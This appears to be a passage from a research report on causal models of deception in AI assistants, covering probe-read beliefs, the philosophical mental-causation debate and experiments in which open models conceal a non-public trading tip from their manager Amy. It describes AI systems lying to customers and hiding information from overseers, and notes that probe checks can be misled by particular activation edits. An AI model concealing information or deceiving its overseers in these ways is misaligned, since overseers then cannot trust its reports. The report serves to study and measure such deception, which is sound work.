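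Without B, the variables would pass the test. The activations are stored numbers, so engineers can set them to any values, including pairs that no report would produce. They can also overwrite the reply or cancel the repair order.

"Set B to 1" is ambiguous because different edits to the network can produce that value. After a failing report, adding 2 to both numbers makes the assistant behave exactly as it would after a passing report. Adding 4 to a alone produces the same B and the same statement to the customer, but the assistant still orders the repair, so it appears to be lying. Adding 4 to b alone also sets B to 1, but it stops the repair without changing the statement. An engineer who checked only the probe would count all three edits as equally successful. One who also checked the statement would still mistake the apparent liar for a sincere assistant with a changed belief.

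### Can the belief cause the statement?

An investigator may want to say that the assistant told the customer the brakes work because it believed so. Philosophers have long worried about such explanations of people's actions. Blanchard summarises Jaegwon Kim's argument that if a brain state is enough to produce an action, and the belief is distinct from that brain state, then the belief plays no part in causing the action. Kim's target was non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones without being identical to them. Its defenders usually point out that many different physical states could realise the same belief.

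Several philosophers hoped that Woodward's account of causation would rescue the belief. Its reliance on interventions seemed to turn an armchair dispute into something one could settle by experiment. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, argues that the account, as Woodward stated it in 2003, does the opposite. In that version, X can cause Y only if an intervention on X is possible, and a manipulation I counts as an intervention on X with respect to Y only if:

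1. I causes X.
2. I overrides the other causes of X.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts on Y by a path that bypasses X.

Conditions 3 and 4 rule out badly designed experiments. If the manager of a car dealership tells the sales assistant to sound warmer and cuts prices the same morning, the manager can't conclude from a rise in sales that the warmer tone caused it.

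Baumgartner's argument, with the belief B, the network state H and the statement M in place of his own variables, goes as follows:

1. H causes M by a path that does not go through B.
2. B supervenes on H. This relation isn't causal, and B is not identical to H.
3. Nothing can therefore change B without changing H.
4. Any manipulation of B is therefore correlated with another cause of M, which condition 4 forbids.
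5. So no intervention on B with respect to M is possible, and B does not cause M.

Leaving H out of the model doesn't help, because the conditions on an intervention refer to all the causes of M, including those outside the model. Baumgartner shows that limiting the conditions to the model's own variables would produce false causes. In the manager's case (own example), if the model contains his instruction, the assistant's warmth and the sales, but not the price cut, the instruction counts as an intervention and warmth is wrongly identified as a cause of the sales.

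A defender could also say that the question is meaningless. Woodward wrote in 2008 that a causal claim is ill-defined if the interventions associated with it are impossible for logical, conceptual or perhaps metaphysical reasons. Baumgartner points out in *The Logical Form of Interventionism* that this differs from Woodward's 2003 theory, which makes a claim false if no intervention is possible. Under the 2008 theory, "every variable causes itself" becomes meaningless when it ought to be false, because nobody can intervene on a variable with respect to itself. This defence doesn't help an investigator who wants to say that the belief produced the statement, because it makes that claim meaningless.

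### What to hold fixed

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that such arguments are mistaken about what to hold fixed. In Baumgartner's reconstruction, Woodward's amendment exempts variables related by supervenience or definition. A manipulation of B can then be an intervention on B even if it is correlated with H and affects M through H. When testing whether B directly causes M, one holds fixed the variables that have ordinary causal or correlational ties to B or M, but not the states that underlie either.

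The amendment has sensible precedents. Total cholesterol can't be changed while HDL and LDL are held at their old values, so nobody would test its effect that way. Researchers also can't give a patient a drug while holding its chemistry fixed, and they don't conclude that the drug has no effect. Under the amendment, adding 2 to both activations in the two-number network after a failing report counts as an intervention on B. This changes the assistant's words, so the belief causes the statement.

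Baumgartner replies that these precedents don't cover the disputed case. Total cholesterol consists entirely of HDL and LDL, so it can't have effects of its own that an experimenter might confuse with theirs. Medical researchers likewise assume that a single process, described coarsely or in detail, leads from the pill to recovery. But non-reductive physicalists say that the belief does not reduce to the brain state, and some add that it has causal powers of its own. If two irreducible factors varied together for any other reason, an experimenter would insist on separating them before crediting either one with an effect.

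Baumgartner also compares two diagrams, one with an arrow from the belief to the physical effect and one without. Their predictions differ only for an experiment that changes the belief while holding the underlying state fixed, which nobody can perform. The amended definition still always requires the arrow. Baumgartner sees two ways to understand this requirement. It may be a claim that beliefs always have effects, for which he finds no argument in the literature. Or it may be a convention for drawing diagrams, and someone who preferred fewer arrows could adopt the opposite one. His later paper *The Inherent Empirical Underdetermination of Mental Causation* (2018) concludes that if the mental supervenes on the physical without reducing to it, no empirical evidence can show that the mental has effects.

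Woodward answers that two diagrams that agree about every possible manipulation describe the same causal structure, so it makes no sense to ask which is true. This seems good enough for studying deception, because the investigator needs to know what the assistant would have said in a different state, and both diagrams imply the same answer. But she can't present a steering experiment as evidence that the belief was a cause in addition to the activations, since no result could have counted against that claim.

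The amendment also gives the belief less independence than it may appear to. Suppose H affects a later layer, which alone determines the statement. If that layer's activations stay fixed, changing the belief and H together no longer changes the statement, so the belief is a direct cause only of the later layer. Baumgartner derives the same result for any chain of physical effects, where the belief's influence beyond the first link coincides with that of its underlying state.

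### Excluding too much, or too little

Blanchard shows that the original argument, which concludes that a belief can't cause an action, also implies that firing a gun doesn't cause the victim's death, because the gun can't fire without a change in its particles. Most people would reject that conclusion. The same reasoning applies to H, the network's activations (this report's extension of Blanchard's point). Activations are patterns of charge in a computer's memory, and many different patterns, on different chips, can store the same numbers. An engineer who says that the belief doesn't cause the action because the activations do will also have to say that the activations don't cause it because the charges do.

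However, Blanchard also finds that Woodward's amendment errs in the other direction, because it counts a whole as a cause when only some of its parts are. The two-number network is an example (own working). The assistant's statement depends only on a. But B is the sum of a and b, so the amended definition lets an intervention on B vary both numbers. Adding 2 to both changes the statement, so B counts as a cause of it.

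Woodward's requirement that a cause have the same effect however it is brought about would rule this out. B = 1 does not meet the requirement, because B is also 1 when a = −1 and b = 3, and the assistant then says "they fail." B = 1 would meet it if inspection reports were the only way to change the network, because a and b would then both be 1 whenever B = 1.

Woodward suspects that a higher-level variable also needs a certain coherence, though he admits that he can't state this condition precisely. A heat bath, for example, acts on all the molecules of a gas together. Giving the assistant a different report is similar, because it changes everything in the network that normally responds to reports. Adding 4 to a single activation is more like pushing a few molecules by hand, so there is less reason to call the result a change of belief.

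### May the two variables share a model?

A strict reading of independent manipulability forbids a model that includes both the belief B and the network state H. Woodward's amended definitions still apply to any set of variables, even one that violates this requirement, because they don't require holding H fixed while B changes. Under these definitions, a modeller may keep both variables as long as she draws no conclusions from the cells for combinations of B and H that cannot occur.

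Two variables can be separately settable without being distinct enough to be cause and effect. Suppose (own working) that researchers fit a second probe, for deception, to the two-number network. It subtracts b from a and sets D to 1 if the result is above 1. In the table of states, D is 1 exactly when the assistant tells the customer that the brakes work and orders a repair. B and D can take all four combinations, but they summarize the same two numbers, and adding 4 to a changes both. Under the amended definition, which lets a and b vary freely, the belief would count as a cause of the deception.

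Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, avoid this with a stricter rule. They evaluate causal claims only in sets of variables that satisfy independent fixability and describe events that don't overlap in space and time. B and D describe the same activations at the same moment, so the rule doesn't allow both in the same model.

But they also show that Baumgartner's conclusion still applies to the belief when the variables are chosen carefully. Suppose that B causes M. Then some acceptable set contains B and M, but not H, and in it an intervention on B changes M. Replacing B with H gives another acceptable set, in which a suitable change in H changes M, so H also causes M. The same substitution shows that whatever intervenes on B also causes H. Every intervention on B therefore reaches M by two paths, one through B and one through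 H, and both variables change each time. Their definition of an intervention, which is already looser than the original, forbids this, so the supposition leads to a contradiction. Unlike Kim's argument, this one doesn't assume that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya propose that the physical state sets only the probability of a belief. In their example, a mental variable has two values and a physical variable has four. The four physical states give the first mental value probabilities of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. In the first three states, either mental value can occur, so someone could change the mental value without changing the physical state. Because this previously missing experiment can now be done, mental causation is possible again.

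A joint-settings table for Gebharter and Sekatskaya's example (own working) has eight cells. One is still empty, because the physical state that gives the first mental value probability 0 never occurs with that value. The set therefore fails the strict requirement, though it would pass if every physical state left some chance of both values. Gebharter and Sekatskaya acknowledge a drawback of their proposal. If a belief can change a physical outcome while its physical basis stays fixed, physical causes no longer suffice for physical events. They suggest either accepting this or letting beliefs cause only other mental states.

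The proposal seems to add little for artificial networks. When a model picks its next word at random, the randomness enters after the network has computed its scores, so it gives no reason to think that the same weights and activations could carry different beliefs. A truth probe's score of 0.75 expresses uncertainty about whether the sentence is true, so it gives no such reason either. The relation does become probabilistic if H records only part of the network, such as one layer, and the belief also depends on the rest, but including the rest in H removes the chance.

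Weslake argues that the best formulation of interventionism implies that Kim's exclusion principle is false. But he thinks everyone in the debate has assumed a principle about how physical properties relate to mental ones, and that an exclusion argument that doesn't rely on this principle exposes a weakness in interventionism.

### Three things B could be

The philosophers' dispute is about beliefs that depend on a physical state without reducing to it. Whether a belief variable taken from a network fits that description depends on what the modeller means by the variable.

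B may be just the probe's output, the result of a formula applied to the activations. It then relates to H as total cholesterol relates to HDL and LDL, and Baumgartner's worry doesn't arise, because B has no causal powers of its own. The empty cells are empty by definition. If a monitoring program logs the result and acts on it, the logged number is a separate variable, like the grader's verdict. Overwriting that number would change what the monitor does without changing the network or the belief.

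B may be the belief itself, a property of the whole network that the probe only detects. The probe can then be wrong, so its reading and the belief can vary separately. B still supervenes on the network's complete state, so a complete state cannot be combined with any belief other than the one it realises. If H covers only one layer, the same value of H can occur with different beliefs, since other layers may carry the belief. In ordinary running, the text so far and the weights also determine every activation, but engineers interrupt this process whenever they steer the network, so it doesn't rule out any combinations.

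On the behavioural definition, an agent's belief depends partly on how it would act if it had observed something else, so the network's activations on the present input don't determine the belief. Suppose (own working) that some unit in the network is 0 whenever the report passes the brakes. Changing the weights that carry its output onward makes no difference after a passing report, but it may change what the assistant says after a failing one. Engineers could in this way make the assistant that always says "they work" truthful. It would then have a belief about a car that passed, even though its activations and reply for that car hadn't changed.

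| What B is | Can B and H be set separately? | Why not, or on what condition |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's output | No | The formula defines B from H |
| The probe's output, saved in a log | Yes | Somebody can edit the log |
| A property of the whole network | No, if H is the complete state | The state realises the belief |
| A disposition to act | Yes, if H is the activations on one input | The weights must be free to change |

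If the model includes the weights, the disposition can't be set separately from them either, because the weights determine what the network would do with any input. The disposition also can't be set separately from the statement if speech is the agent's only act. The probe's output avoids this second problem if the probe reads the activations before the reply begins. An investigator can then write any reply, so B and M can take all four combinations once H is out of the model.

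The disposition reading matters most for deception because it concerns what the assistant would do with other evidence. It is also the one that a probe of a single conversation can't establish. The evaluator would have to run the network on other inputs, as she does when she varies the inspection report and watches the repair orders.

### Changing the state and measuring the statement

Shkolnikov notes that interventions which make a model's outputs more or less truthful show causal control over some property associated with truthful output. They don't show that a model which says something false prefers it because it misleads somebody. In the two-number network, for example, raising a makes the assistant tell customers that the brakes work, so an engineer can control the statement by changing a, but nothing in the network represents the customer.

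His own experiments change the text the model reads, and the activations change as a result. He used two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and again read their preferences from their scores for the possible answers. One experiment relies on supervenience, though he doesn't use the term. He showed a model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which it had chosen. Up to that question, every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so a secret choice could not have differed between runs. But the answers were spread over the ten options.

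When the text instead said that the secret choice was number 8, with the game and the final question unchanged, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. The sentence establishing the choice made the difference. In a further check that asked for the option's content instead of its number, both models recovered it in all 160 cases. The experiment shows that the earlier answers did not report a choice made in that run. It does not rule out a leaning common to all the runs, since that would require no difference in state between them.

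Another experiment comes closer to deception. In its text, a trading system called Alpha receives a non-public tip, trades on it, and then has to say whether it received non-public information before the announcement. In one version, Alpha's manager Amy knows only what the report tells her about the trade, and in the other she has already seen the tip. Shkolnikov kept the payoff neutral in both.

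| Increase in preference for concealment when Amy doesn't know | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Positively worded questions | 59 points | 25 points |
| Negatively worded questions | 8 points | 1 point |
| Average | 33 points | 13 points |

A model that denied the tip out of habit would do so whether or not Amy knew. The gap between the two cases is therefore evidence that concealment responds to whether the listener can still be misled. An experiment that only raises or lowers truthfulness can't provide this evidence. But the experiment doesn't show that the edit changed only the model's belief about Amy. The two versions contain different sentences, nobody measured the belief separately, and a follow-up on the exact wording was inconclusive. The effect also nearly vanished when the question was worded negatively, so part of it must come from how the model handles questions.

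A label on an intervention can be misleading as well. Shkolnikov gave Alpha the stated objective of maximising returns, which should encourage concealment when it protects the gains and discourage it when it forfeits them. With positively worded questions, the objective raised Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealing paid and by 3 points when it cost money, and raised Qwen's by 9 and 4 points. The instruction changed behaviour, but not as a wish for higher returns would. He treats this comparison as exploratory, because the models had not reliably taken in the payoffs. Similarly, calling a direction in a network "truth" or "deception" doesn't ensure that increasing activations along it has the effects of a changed belief or motive.

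An engineer could combine the two methods by steering the network in both versions of the story (own suggestion, with invented numbers). Suppose that without steering, the model conceals the tip in 60% of runs when Amy doesn't know and in 30% when she does. If steering lowers these rates to 40% and 10%, the model conceals the tip less often, but what Amy knows still makes a difference of 30 percentage points. If steering lowers the first rate to 30% and leaves the second unchanged, what Amy knows no longer affects how often the model conceals the tip. In that case, the model might no longer represent what Amy knows, or might represent it without acting on it. Asking the steered model what Amy knows would help to distinguish these possibilities, provided that steering had not also changed how it answers questions.

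## Four ways to repair a model with dependent variables

A modeller who finds empty cells in a joint-settings table can drop a variable, replace it with one that varies separately, keep it and write the dependence into the model as a constraint, or keep it and limit which variables anyone may set. The sales assistant is a convenient test for all four repairs. Its variables for the brakes (X), the message (M) and the message's falsity (F) leave four of the eight cells empty. Each repair stops a calculation from using the empty cells, but the repairs differ in which claims about falsehood the modeller can still make.

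### Dropping a variable

The simplest repair is to delete F, the variable for falsity, because its value can be worked out from X and M. The three-part definition of deception still works, since it never requires setting F, and false statements can still be counted.

The model can no longer directly represent that an agent aims at falsehood. Tying the contrary assistant's intentions to settings partly makes up for this, because a reader can infer the assistant's aim from the pattern.

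Dropping variables can go too far. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss an engineer who throws a switch and sends a train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station, and the train arrives on time. In a model whose only cause is S, the position of the switch, throwing the switch did not cause the arrival, because the train arrives whatever S is. But this model can't represent a train that fails to arrive, so it can't be used to work out whether a rockfall would have mattered. Similarly, a model with only the assistant's message and the customer's purchase can show which words lead to sales, but not which of them were lies.

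### Replacing it with something that can vary

Variables for whether the train is on the left track and whether it is on the right can't both be 1, so Halpern and Hitchcock replace them with LB and RB, for whether the left or the right track is blocked. The train then arrives if the track it takes is clear. If S is 1 for the left track and 0 for the right, the equation for arrival is (own working):

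A = S(1 − LB) + (1 − S)(1 − RB)

All eight combinations of S, LB and RB are possible, since rocks can fall on either track, both or neither, whichever way the switch points. The new variables describe obstacles, which have their own causes, while the discarded ones described where the train went, which the switch largely determines.

The replacement also changes the answer to the causal question. Halpern and Hitchcock start from a definition on which one event causes another if the second depends on the first under some contingency. If the right track were blocked, the train would arrive only if the engineer threw the switch, so throwing it counts as a cause of the arrival even when both tracks are clear. They then disregard contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened, which lets one again deny that the switch was a cause. A modeller who replaces a variable should check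 whether she accepts the new causal verdicts.

For the assistant, one replacement for F is the grader's recorded verdict, which a clerk can alter without touching the car or the message. Another, based on the train example, is to represent the events that make a statement false (own example). Let L be 1 if the inspection report gets lost on its way to the assistant, which then assumes that the brakes work. Let O be 1 if the dealer has ordered the assistant to deny faults. Then M = max(X, L, O). When the brakes fail, L and O give four cases.

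| Report lost (L) | Order to deny faults (O) | What the assistant says |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "They fail", which is true |
| 1 | 0 | "They work", an honest mistake |
| 0 | 1 | "They work", a lie |
| 1 | 1 | "They work", which it believes and would have had to say anyway |

The same four cases can occur when the brakes work, so every combination of X, L and O is possible. An investigator can now ask what made the statement false. Withdrawing the order would have produced a true statement in the third row but not in the fourth, just as removing the match doesn't save a forest that lightning has also struck. F doesn't distinguish these two cases. But L and O don't show whether anybody wanted the statement to be false, since a dealer who gives such an order presumably just wants to sell cars.

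### Keeping it under a constraint

The third option keeps F and tells the model which combinations can't occur. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, supply the formalism. A model has three parts:

- the variables, with the values each can take;
- equations for some of the variables, but not necessarily all;
- a set C of permitted states, where a state is a combination of values for all the variables, including the background factors.

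C is the table of joint settings with the empty cells removed. An ordinary structural causal model is the special case where C contains every combination and every variable inside the model has an equation.

The claim "if Y were set to y, φ would hold" is true in a given setting if φ holds in every permitted state that satisfies the equations still in force. There may now be several such states or none.

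The formalism also needs a new operation, which Beckers and colleagues write as disc. Disconnecting a variable removes its equation without replacing it with a constant, so the variable can take any value that the constraint and the other equations allow. If the variable's range is finite, a claim holds after disconnecting it exactly when the claim holds after setting it to each of its values in turn.

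Their main example is cholesterol. Diet determines the levels of three kinds, HDL, LDL and VLDL. LDL adds to the plaque in a patient's arteries and HDL reduces it. VLDL raises the level of triglycerides, fats that add to the plaque. Total cholesterol has no equation, and the constraint requires it to equal the sum of the three. Doctors have reason to want all four in one model because they can't easily measure LDL. They estimate it from the total, the HDL level and a VLDL level that they infer from the triglycerides.

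Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a patient has LDL cholesterol of 120, HDL of 50 and VLDL of 30, for a total of 200, and that someone sets the total to 220.

| Disconnected | Result | Plaque |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No solution, since the parts still add up to 200 | No answer |
| LDL | LDL rises to 140 | Rises |
| HDL | HDL rises to 70 | Falls |
| VLDL | VLDL rises to 50, and triglycerides with it | Rises |
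| All three | Any three levels that add up to 220 | Could go either way |

The last row is the ambiguous intervention that Spirtes and Scheines described. The three rows above it are named ways of carrying it out. A doctor who asks for the effect of a higher total has to say which row she means.

### Setting falsity in the constrained model

The same method works for the assistant (own working). X has an equation that sets its value by chance. The assistant's policy supplies the equation for M, which is M = X for an honest assistant. F has no equation, and only the four states in which F = |M − X| are permitted. Suppose the brakes fail, so the honest assistant says "they fail", and an investigator sets F to 1.

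| Disconnected | Solutions | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | The message stays true |
| M | X = 0, M = 1 | The message changes, and hides the fault |
| X | None | The assistant reports the brakes correctly in either state |
| X, with M held at 0 | X = 1, M = 0 | The fact changes, and the message is now out of date |
| X and M | Both of the above | Ambiguous |

In the third row, the brakes may be in either state, but the honest policy still applies, so the message matches them in both. No permitted state has F = 1. Every claim about what would happen "if the message were false" is therefore vacuously true, including both that the customer would buy the car and that he would not.

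Beckers and colleagues give a simple example of this. A model contains the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and vulnerable patients suffer heatstroke at 40 °C or above. On a 35 °C day, someone sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104 without disconnecting the Celsius variable. Since 35 °C is 95 °F, the model has no solution, so "the patient has heatstroke" and "the patient doesn't have heatstroke" both come out true. If the Celsius variable is disconnected, it moves to 40 and the patient has heatstroke.

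This danger arises in practice because software usually behaves this way. In Python, for example, checking whether a condition holds for every item in an empty list returns `True`. A modeller can protect herself by using the formal language to state that at least one solution exists, and requiring this to be true before she accepts any answer.

### Guarantees with no solution, or with several

The intention test requires a single value for what the alternative policy would earn under a guarantee. That value is undefined if there is no solution and may not be unique if there are several.

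In the selling example, the assistant earns 1 for every "they work". Suppose the brakes fail in half of the cars. If we guarantee that the message is false when the brakes fail, but leave the honest policy in force, the model has no solution. If we read the test as a claim about every solution, it is then true that the honest policy "would earn at least as much", so the assistant counts as intending its statement to be false. But it is equally true that the honest policy would earn less, so the verdict means nothing.

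Representing the fact with two variables can give a better result (own working). Let X₁ be the state of the brakes when the assistant inspects them and X₂ their state when the customer drives away. Normally X₂ = X₁. The message depends on X₁ and is false if it doesn't match X₂. We can disconnect X₂ from X₁ without changing the honest policy, as when the assistant truthfully reports what it saw and then somebody repairs or damages the brakes. The table shows what the honest policy earns when the message is guaranteed to be false wherever each assistant's own policy would make it false. Each assistant's own policy earns 1, and the contrary assistant earns its 1 when the message is false.

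| Disconnected | Paid as the contrary assistant | Paid as the selling assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No solution | No solution |
| M | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| M and X₂ | 1 | 0.5 or 1 |

If we disconnect the message, the test finds that both assistants intend the falsehood. This is uninformative because, in any one setting, making the message false is the same as changing the message, and the test always finds that an agent intends its own decision. If we disconnect the later fact, the test correctly finds that only the contrary assistant intends the falsehood.

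An ordinary model with F as a node also implied that the contrary agent intended falsehood, but only by treating a true report as false. Here the honest report is actually false, because the brakes changed after the inspection. It also no longer matters whether the equation for the pay uses F or |M − X₂|, since the two have the same value in every permitted state.

The method can't handle facts that couldn't have been otherwise. When the AI tutor says that 391 is prime, no permitted state makes the statement true, and when an honest tutor says that 391 is not prime, no permitted state makes it false. Disconnecting the fact gives no solution, and the verdicts are vacuous again.

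This calculation is only a sketch, and there seems to be no published definition of intention for models with constraints. The models of Beckers and colleagues contain no agents or utilities. Ward and colleagues define intention in ordinary structural causal models. Their theorem that an intended outcome must lie on a path from decision to utility doesn't apply here without changes, because F has no equation and so no arrow leads to it.

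The earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) restates, lets an agent intend only feasible outcomes, meaning those its action produces in some setting it considers possible. For an assistant that always says "they work", both a true and a false statement are feasible, because some brakes work and some don't. To find out which the assistant prefers, the definition still fixes F at 1 for every car, including those whose brakes work (own working). Preventing this would require feasibility to hold in each setting separately.

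### Beliefs and network states

Constraints are also a good way to relate a belief to the network state that carries it. Beckers and colleagues point out that if a function maps the values of a detailed model to those of a coarser one, a constraint can join the two models. They describe their framework as a formal version of Woodward's informal suggestions, including his amendment.

In the two-number network, a and b are both −1 after a failing report, and the probe's output B is 1 if their sum is above 0. The assistant says "they work" if a is above 0, and orders a repair if b is below 0. Suppose an engineer sets B to 1 (own working).

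- **With a disconnected,** a must be above 1. The assistant tells the customer that the brakes work and still orders a repair.
- **With b disconnected,** b must be above 1. The assistant says that the brakes fail and orders nothing.
- **With both disconnected,** the assistant may say either.

In the first two cases there are many solutions, but the assistant does the same thing in all of them. An intervention can therefore determine the assistant's behaviour without determining what happens in the network. This is easiest to see with this repair, because it is the only one that keeps both B and the activations as variables that one can set.

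### Constraints that lapse

Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, proposed a related formalism, the causal constraints model, to describe systems that settle into equilibrium, such as a chemical reaction whose final concentrations depend on the initial ones. They proved that ordinary structural models can't always describe such systems. Each constraint is an equation together with a list of the interventions under which it stays active. For example, "supply equals demand" holds whatever anyone does to supply or demand, but not if someone fixes the price. An ordinary structural equation is a constraint that stops being active only when someone sets the variable it determines.

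Some constraints hold under every intervention, such as the ideal gas law for the pressure and temperature of a gas in a fixed volume. An ordinary model needs two copies of this law, one for each variable, and it still returns a solution when someone sets both variables to values that break the law. The constrained model returns no solution in that case. Blom and colleagues treat redescriptions in the same way. A model of salad dressing can include both the amounts of oil and vinegar and their proportions, because the formulas for the proportions are always active.

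In the assistant example (own working), the equation F = |M − X| would always be active, and the policy equation M = X would stop applying when someone sets M. Setting F to 1 would still have no solution. The modeller can fix this by making the policy equation stop applying when someone sets F too, so that "set F" means "change the message". She makes this choice once for the whole model, whereas with disconnection she makes it for each question. Beckers and colleagues note that the earlier framework has no operation like disconnection.

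In return, constraints that lapse can represent rules that change when somebody interferes, which the other formalism can't do directly. One example is the farmer who waives the charge for a trespasser's fire. Another is a customer who believes the assistant until he discovers that its words are scripted, and forcing the message then changes how he responds to it.

The lists don't separate definitions from laws of nature, so the gas law and the salad proportions have the same status. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026), which proposes another formalism of this kind, describes the constraints of Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock as non-causal by definition, like unit conversions. That description fits falsity but not the gas law, because only natural law excludes the combinations that break the gas law. Causal constraints models also had no graphical interpretation when Blom and colleagues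 introduced them, so a modeller can't inspect their arrows to see what an agent could intend.

### Limiting what anyone may set

The last option is to keep the variables as they are and declare which interventions the model allows. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, show why one might need it. Let W, E, S and O be the hours that a person spends in a day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, so that W + E + S + O = 24. A diagram with the person's decision as a common cause of all four wrongly suggests that one could set each separately. Seven hours on each, for example, would add up to 28. Nor can anyone find the effect on health of more work alone, since the extra hours must come from another activity. If someone exercises more and works less, it is unclear whether that was an intervention on exercise or on work. One might go by the person's intention,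 but people don't always understand their own motives.

The shares in an evaluation are linked in the same way (own example). Suppose 40% of a model's answers on a benchmark are lies, 35% are honest and 25% are evasions. Training then reduces the lies to 20%. The other 20 points could have become honest answers or evasions, which matters a good deal to users, but a score of "100% minus lies" rises from 60% to 80% in both cases. Like the effect of more work, the effect of fewer lies is ill-defined because it depends on what replaces them.

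Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose to determine causal direction from a list of elementary actions. X causes Y if every action on the list either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes that relation. In one of their examples, a player may swap a red ball in an urn for a blue one or the reverse, and may add or remove red balls. Swaps change both numbers but preserve their sum, while adding or removing red balls changes the sum but not the number of blue balls. So the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the player could add or remove blue balls instead of red ones, the direction would be reversed (own working).

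The verdict on falsity also depends on which actions are listed (own working). Suppose an evaluator may rewrite the assistant's message (M) or swap the car after the assistant has spoken. Rewriting the message changes both M and its falsity (F), while swapping the car changes only F, so the message causes the falsity. In the coin game from *When Less is More*, the available actions are to turn the coin over or to switch the sender between lying and telling the truth. Switching the sender changes both M and F, while turning the coin changes only M, so the falsity causes the message. Both verdicts are usable as records of what an experimenter can do, but they concern a relation that holds by definition, and the method does not reveal this.

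Algorithms that infer causal graphs from data typically assume that each variable has a well-defined intervention. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, call this assumption hard to defend and say that in real data, variables that are all manipulable are "the exception, not the rule". They offer this as a judgement and don't count how often it holds. A hospital can assign a drug, for example, but it is much less clear what it would mean to set a patient's socio-economic status, which one study may measure by education and another by occupation (this report's example).

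Their reason also differs from the one that applies to F. They accept that every variable may be settable if measured finely enough, but object that researchers can't wait for such measurements. No measurement, however fine, would let anyone set F independently of both M and X.

Soares and colleagues adopt a remedy from the statistician Philip Dawid that also suits F. Each variable that somebody can set gets a companion variable that records the regime. The message's companion can be "idle", when the assistant chooses its own words, "forced to say they work" or "forced to say they fail". The brakes get a similar companion, and F gets none because nobody can set it directly. This makes nine regimes, and the model gives the rate of false statements in each. Suppose half the cars have failing brakes and the assistant always says "they work". The rate is then 50% when both companions are idle,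 0% when a mechanic repairs every car, and 100% when he disables the brakes on every car (own calculation). Choosing U = F or U = |M − X| makes no difference here because the two are equal under every allowed intervention.

Beckers and colleagues note that one can view a forbidden intervention as one with no solution, which would make this repair a special case of theirs. They add that the field still needs a more systematic account of which interventions make sense.

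### What each repair can still express

| Repair | Is falsity in the model? | Can one ask what making a statement false would do? | Can an agent intend falsity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop F | As a formula | Only as a change to the message or the fact | Only as a pattern across settings |
| Replace F | As a formula, beside a record or the events that produce it | Only as a change to one of the variables that remain | It can intend the record |
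| Constrain F | As a variable | Yes, after naming what to disconnect | Perhaps, but nobody has published a definition |
| Limit interventions | As an outcome to observe | Only through the allowed actions | No |

Dropping F is the best choice for applying a definition of deception or counting lies. It needs no new theory, and a modeller can't write a query that asks for something impossible. The constrained model allows the same query and may return a vacuous "true".

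Replacement is the best repair when a real event stands in for the falsehood and something depends on that event, as when a judge's verdict determines a reward. But readers forget the substitution and mistake an agent that seeks a verdict for one that seeks a falsehood.

Limiting interventions matches what most evaluations already do, and it requires experimenters to state which changes they could make. But experimenters then can't distinguish the contrary assistant from the selling assistant by guaranteeing the falsehood, and have to compare what the two assistants say about many cars.

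Constraints are worth their complexity for two purposes. The first is distinguishing an agent that wants its listener to be wrong from one that doesn't care, when the fact can change after the agent has spoken. The second is merging studies of one subject that use different but related variables, which Beckers and colleagues see as a practical use for their models. Some evaluations of deception record the fact and the message, while others record the fact and whether the speaker lied. A constraint could join their results in one model through the shared variable F, with the model stating for each question whether the message or the fact can change (own suggestion).
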